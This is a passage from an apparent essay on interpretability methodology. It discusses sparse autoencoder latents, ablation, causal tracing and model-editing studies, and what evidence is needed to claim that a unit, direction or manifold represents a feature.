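Selective latents don't always form an orderly set. For the size of numbers, up to 12 of the 20 latents were selective, but their responses were erratic and none rose or fell steadily. The erratic responses are stronger evidence of disorder than the lack of a steady rise or fall, because a latent that peaks in the middle of a range can still be part of a good code.

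Names for latents can also be too narrow. The latent that detected depth zero was among the top 20 for more than one task. Bassi and Tomar think that it and three similar latents detect the beginning of a structure, so a researcher who had studied only brackets would have mislabelled them.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. None achieved the ideal of using a small fixed group of latents for a whole manifold, about as many latents as the dimensions it occupies. Reconstructions of families such as weekdays, colours and years kept improving as latents were added well beyond that number, because many partly redundant latents each covered a small region of the manifold.

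The latents for years show how much this can obscure. In most of the autoencoders, some latents were active for years with a particular last digit, and others carried information about the decade. If the code had just one latent for each last digit and one for each decade, the consecutive years 1979 and 1980 would share no latents, while 1977 and 1987 would share one. The number of shared latents would therefore be an unreliable guide to how close two years are.

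An autoencoder that divides a curve into pieces groups different states together, much as the depth planes that Lehar rejected merge different depths into "foreground" and "background". If a researcher labels each state with its most active latent, all the states on one arc get the same label. With 24 evenly spaced latents, each label covers 15 degrees of a circle.

The comparison fails if we keep the latents' activations as well as their labels. Suppose neighbouring latents have directions at 0 and 45 degrees. A state at 10 degrees then gives activations of 0.81 and 0.25, and a state at 15 degrees gives 0.71 and 0.37. The same latent is most active for both states, but the activations differ. Bhalla and colleagues point out more generally that an autoencoder that reconstructs states well must preserve their geometry somewhere in its latents. They recovered much of the structure of weekdays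 and colours by projecting states onto the directions of three latents. We can't recover a depth from merged depth planes in this way, because the model never stored it.

Depth planes also keep their order, since the foreground is always in front of the background. Latents have no useful order in the dictionary, so researchers have to work out which ones belong together. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents better by checking which ones tend to be active together, or to exclude each other, than by comparing their directions. They caution that the method is unreliable when latents respond to a mixture of things.

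Lehar's objection also concerned what is available to a perceiver, whereas an autoencoder is a researcher's tool, and whatever its latents leave out is still in the network's activations. Dividing a family into pieces is also sometimes correct. If a model represents weekdays as seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues argue, seven latents describe it well.

### Damage, edits and location

Researchers often try to locate a feature by ablation, setting a unit's activation to zero or to its average and seeing what the network can no longer do. For example, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) damages a model's performance to locate its capabilities. Such experiments show that a unit matters for a task, but not that the feature is located in that unit. The psychologist Richard Gregory made the same point about brains in 1961, using a radio as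 an analogy. Removing a resistor may make the radio howl, but that doesn't mean the resistor's function is to suppress howling.

If ablating a unit weakens a feature's output, that doesn't show that the feature is localised in that unit. In the rotated code for rain and wind, when a text mentions only rain, setting either unit to zero lowers the rain output from 1 to 0.5, and both units matter equally for wind. Ablation can also miss a feature. If two units carry the same information and the next layer takes the larger activation, removing only one of them changes nothing.

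Editing looks like better evidence, because it changes a behaviour in a chosen way instead of just breaking it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the place where a fact seems to be stored is the best place to change it. They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in the language model GPT-J. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", they added noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", which cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time. The more this raised the probability of "Seattle", the more information about the fact those layers seemed to contain.

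They also used an editing method called ROME to change the weights of one layer so that the model would give a chosen false answer. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits should work best in the layers that tracing picks out. But at layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

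The relationship may be weak partly because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to predict. But these high scores also support Hase and colleagues' main point, because if an edit succeeds at nearly every layer, its success at one layer can't show that the fact was stored there. They also found no useful relationship with other editing methods, models and datasets. The tracing results helped noticeably only when they redesigned the edit to resemble tracing, and even then the choice of layer mattered far more.

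Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, constructed a case where the evidence for a location looks about as strong as it could be. They followed an earlier study that used probes to select 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as the location of truthfulness. Adding a fixed vector at those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, which seems to show that the selected heads are special.

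They then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing the selected heads worked about as well as adjusting all the heads, but editing random ones often worked just as well. When they edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, five of the edits were as effective as the full adjustment, though none of those five heads had stood out in the probing. An edit's success at one head therefore doesn't show that truthfulness is located only there.

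A trained edit can succeed at any location with enough influence on the output, because training puts the required information into the edit. Interchange interventions are less prone to this problem because they copy in values that the network produced on another input. The problem can return if a flexible alignment map determines what is copied, because the map is also trained.

Location can still matter for some purposes. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) trained language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, controlling where the models stored those details. It divided the people into six groups and let each group's details change only a separate random 5% of the adjustable weights. It then used these models to test methods that are supposed to make a model forget.

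The existing methods seemed to work when judged by the models' answers, but they changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. Restricting a simple method to the correct weights erased the details much more robustly. This is compatible with the results on editing, because a change almost anywhere in the model can override an old answer with a new one, while removing information requires changing the weights that store it.

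These models are also artificial, because ordinary training doesn't confine a fact to a chosen 5% of the weights. In the larger model, 5% is still hundreds of millions of weights scattered throughout the network, and each group of 200 people shares one such set. The details are localised compared with the whole model, but probably distributed within their own set.

### What each claim requires

The claims about units, directions and manifolds are ordered from most specific to most general. A unit is a direction that lies along one axis, and Bhalla and colleagues treat a direction as the simplest kind of manifold, a straight ray. Evidence for a more general claim therefore doesn't establish a more specific one. The table applies the three standards to each claim for representations of the months or another family.

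| Claim | Topographic | Topological | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This unit is the feature" | **Needed:** unit positions fixed in advance, with distances between units that match distances between feature values. **Overclaim:** calling a cluster of selective units a map. | **Needed:** states for neighbouring values closer together than other states. **Overclaim:** assuming that one unit per value preserves the order of the values. | **Needed:** privileged axes, and swaps of the unit's activation that change the output as predicted and leave other features alone. **Overclaim:** "ablating it hurts, so the feature is there". |
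| "This direction is the feature" | **Needed:** units with positions, and a pattern of weights across them that has the layout of the family. **Overclaim:** treating a direction as a place in the network. | **Needed:** individual states, not just averages, in the right order along the direction. **Overclaim:** inferring an order because one direction explains most of the variation. | **Needed:** steps along the direction that change the output by the predicted amount, compared with equal steps in other directions. **Overclaim:** treating successful steering as proof that nothing else carries the feature. |
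| "This manifold carries the feature family" | **Needed:** units with positions, and activity that moves across them as the value changes. **Overclaim:** describing a curve in activation space as a physical map. | **Needed:** the right loops and neighbours, and states between the sampled values if the family is continuous. **Overclaim:** drawing a smooth curve through a few averages. | **Needed:** an operation in the network that moves states along the manifold, and outputs that depend on it. **Overclaim:** assuming that a ring of months does calendar arithmetic. |

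The hidden units of an ordinary network have no positions, so no claim about them can meet any standard in the topographic column. A claim can still meet the topological and functional standards, as the one about the curve for line length in Claude 3.5 Haiku largely does. Only the functional column requires interventions, and most of its overclaims come from using an intervention that would have succeeded even if the claim were false. Researchers can guard against this by trying the same intervention on other units, directions or heads, and optimising it just as hard there. When Wang and Veitch did this, the heads they had selected no longer looked special.
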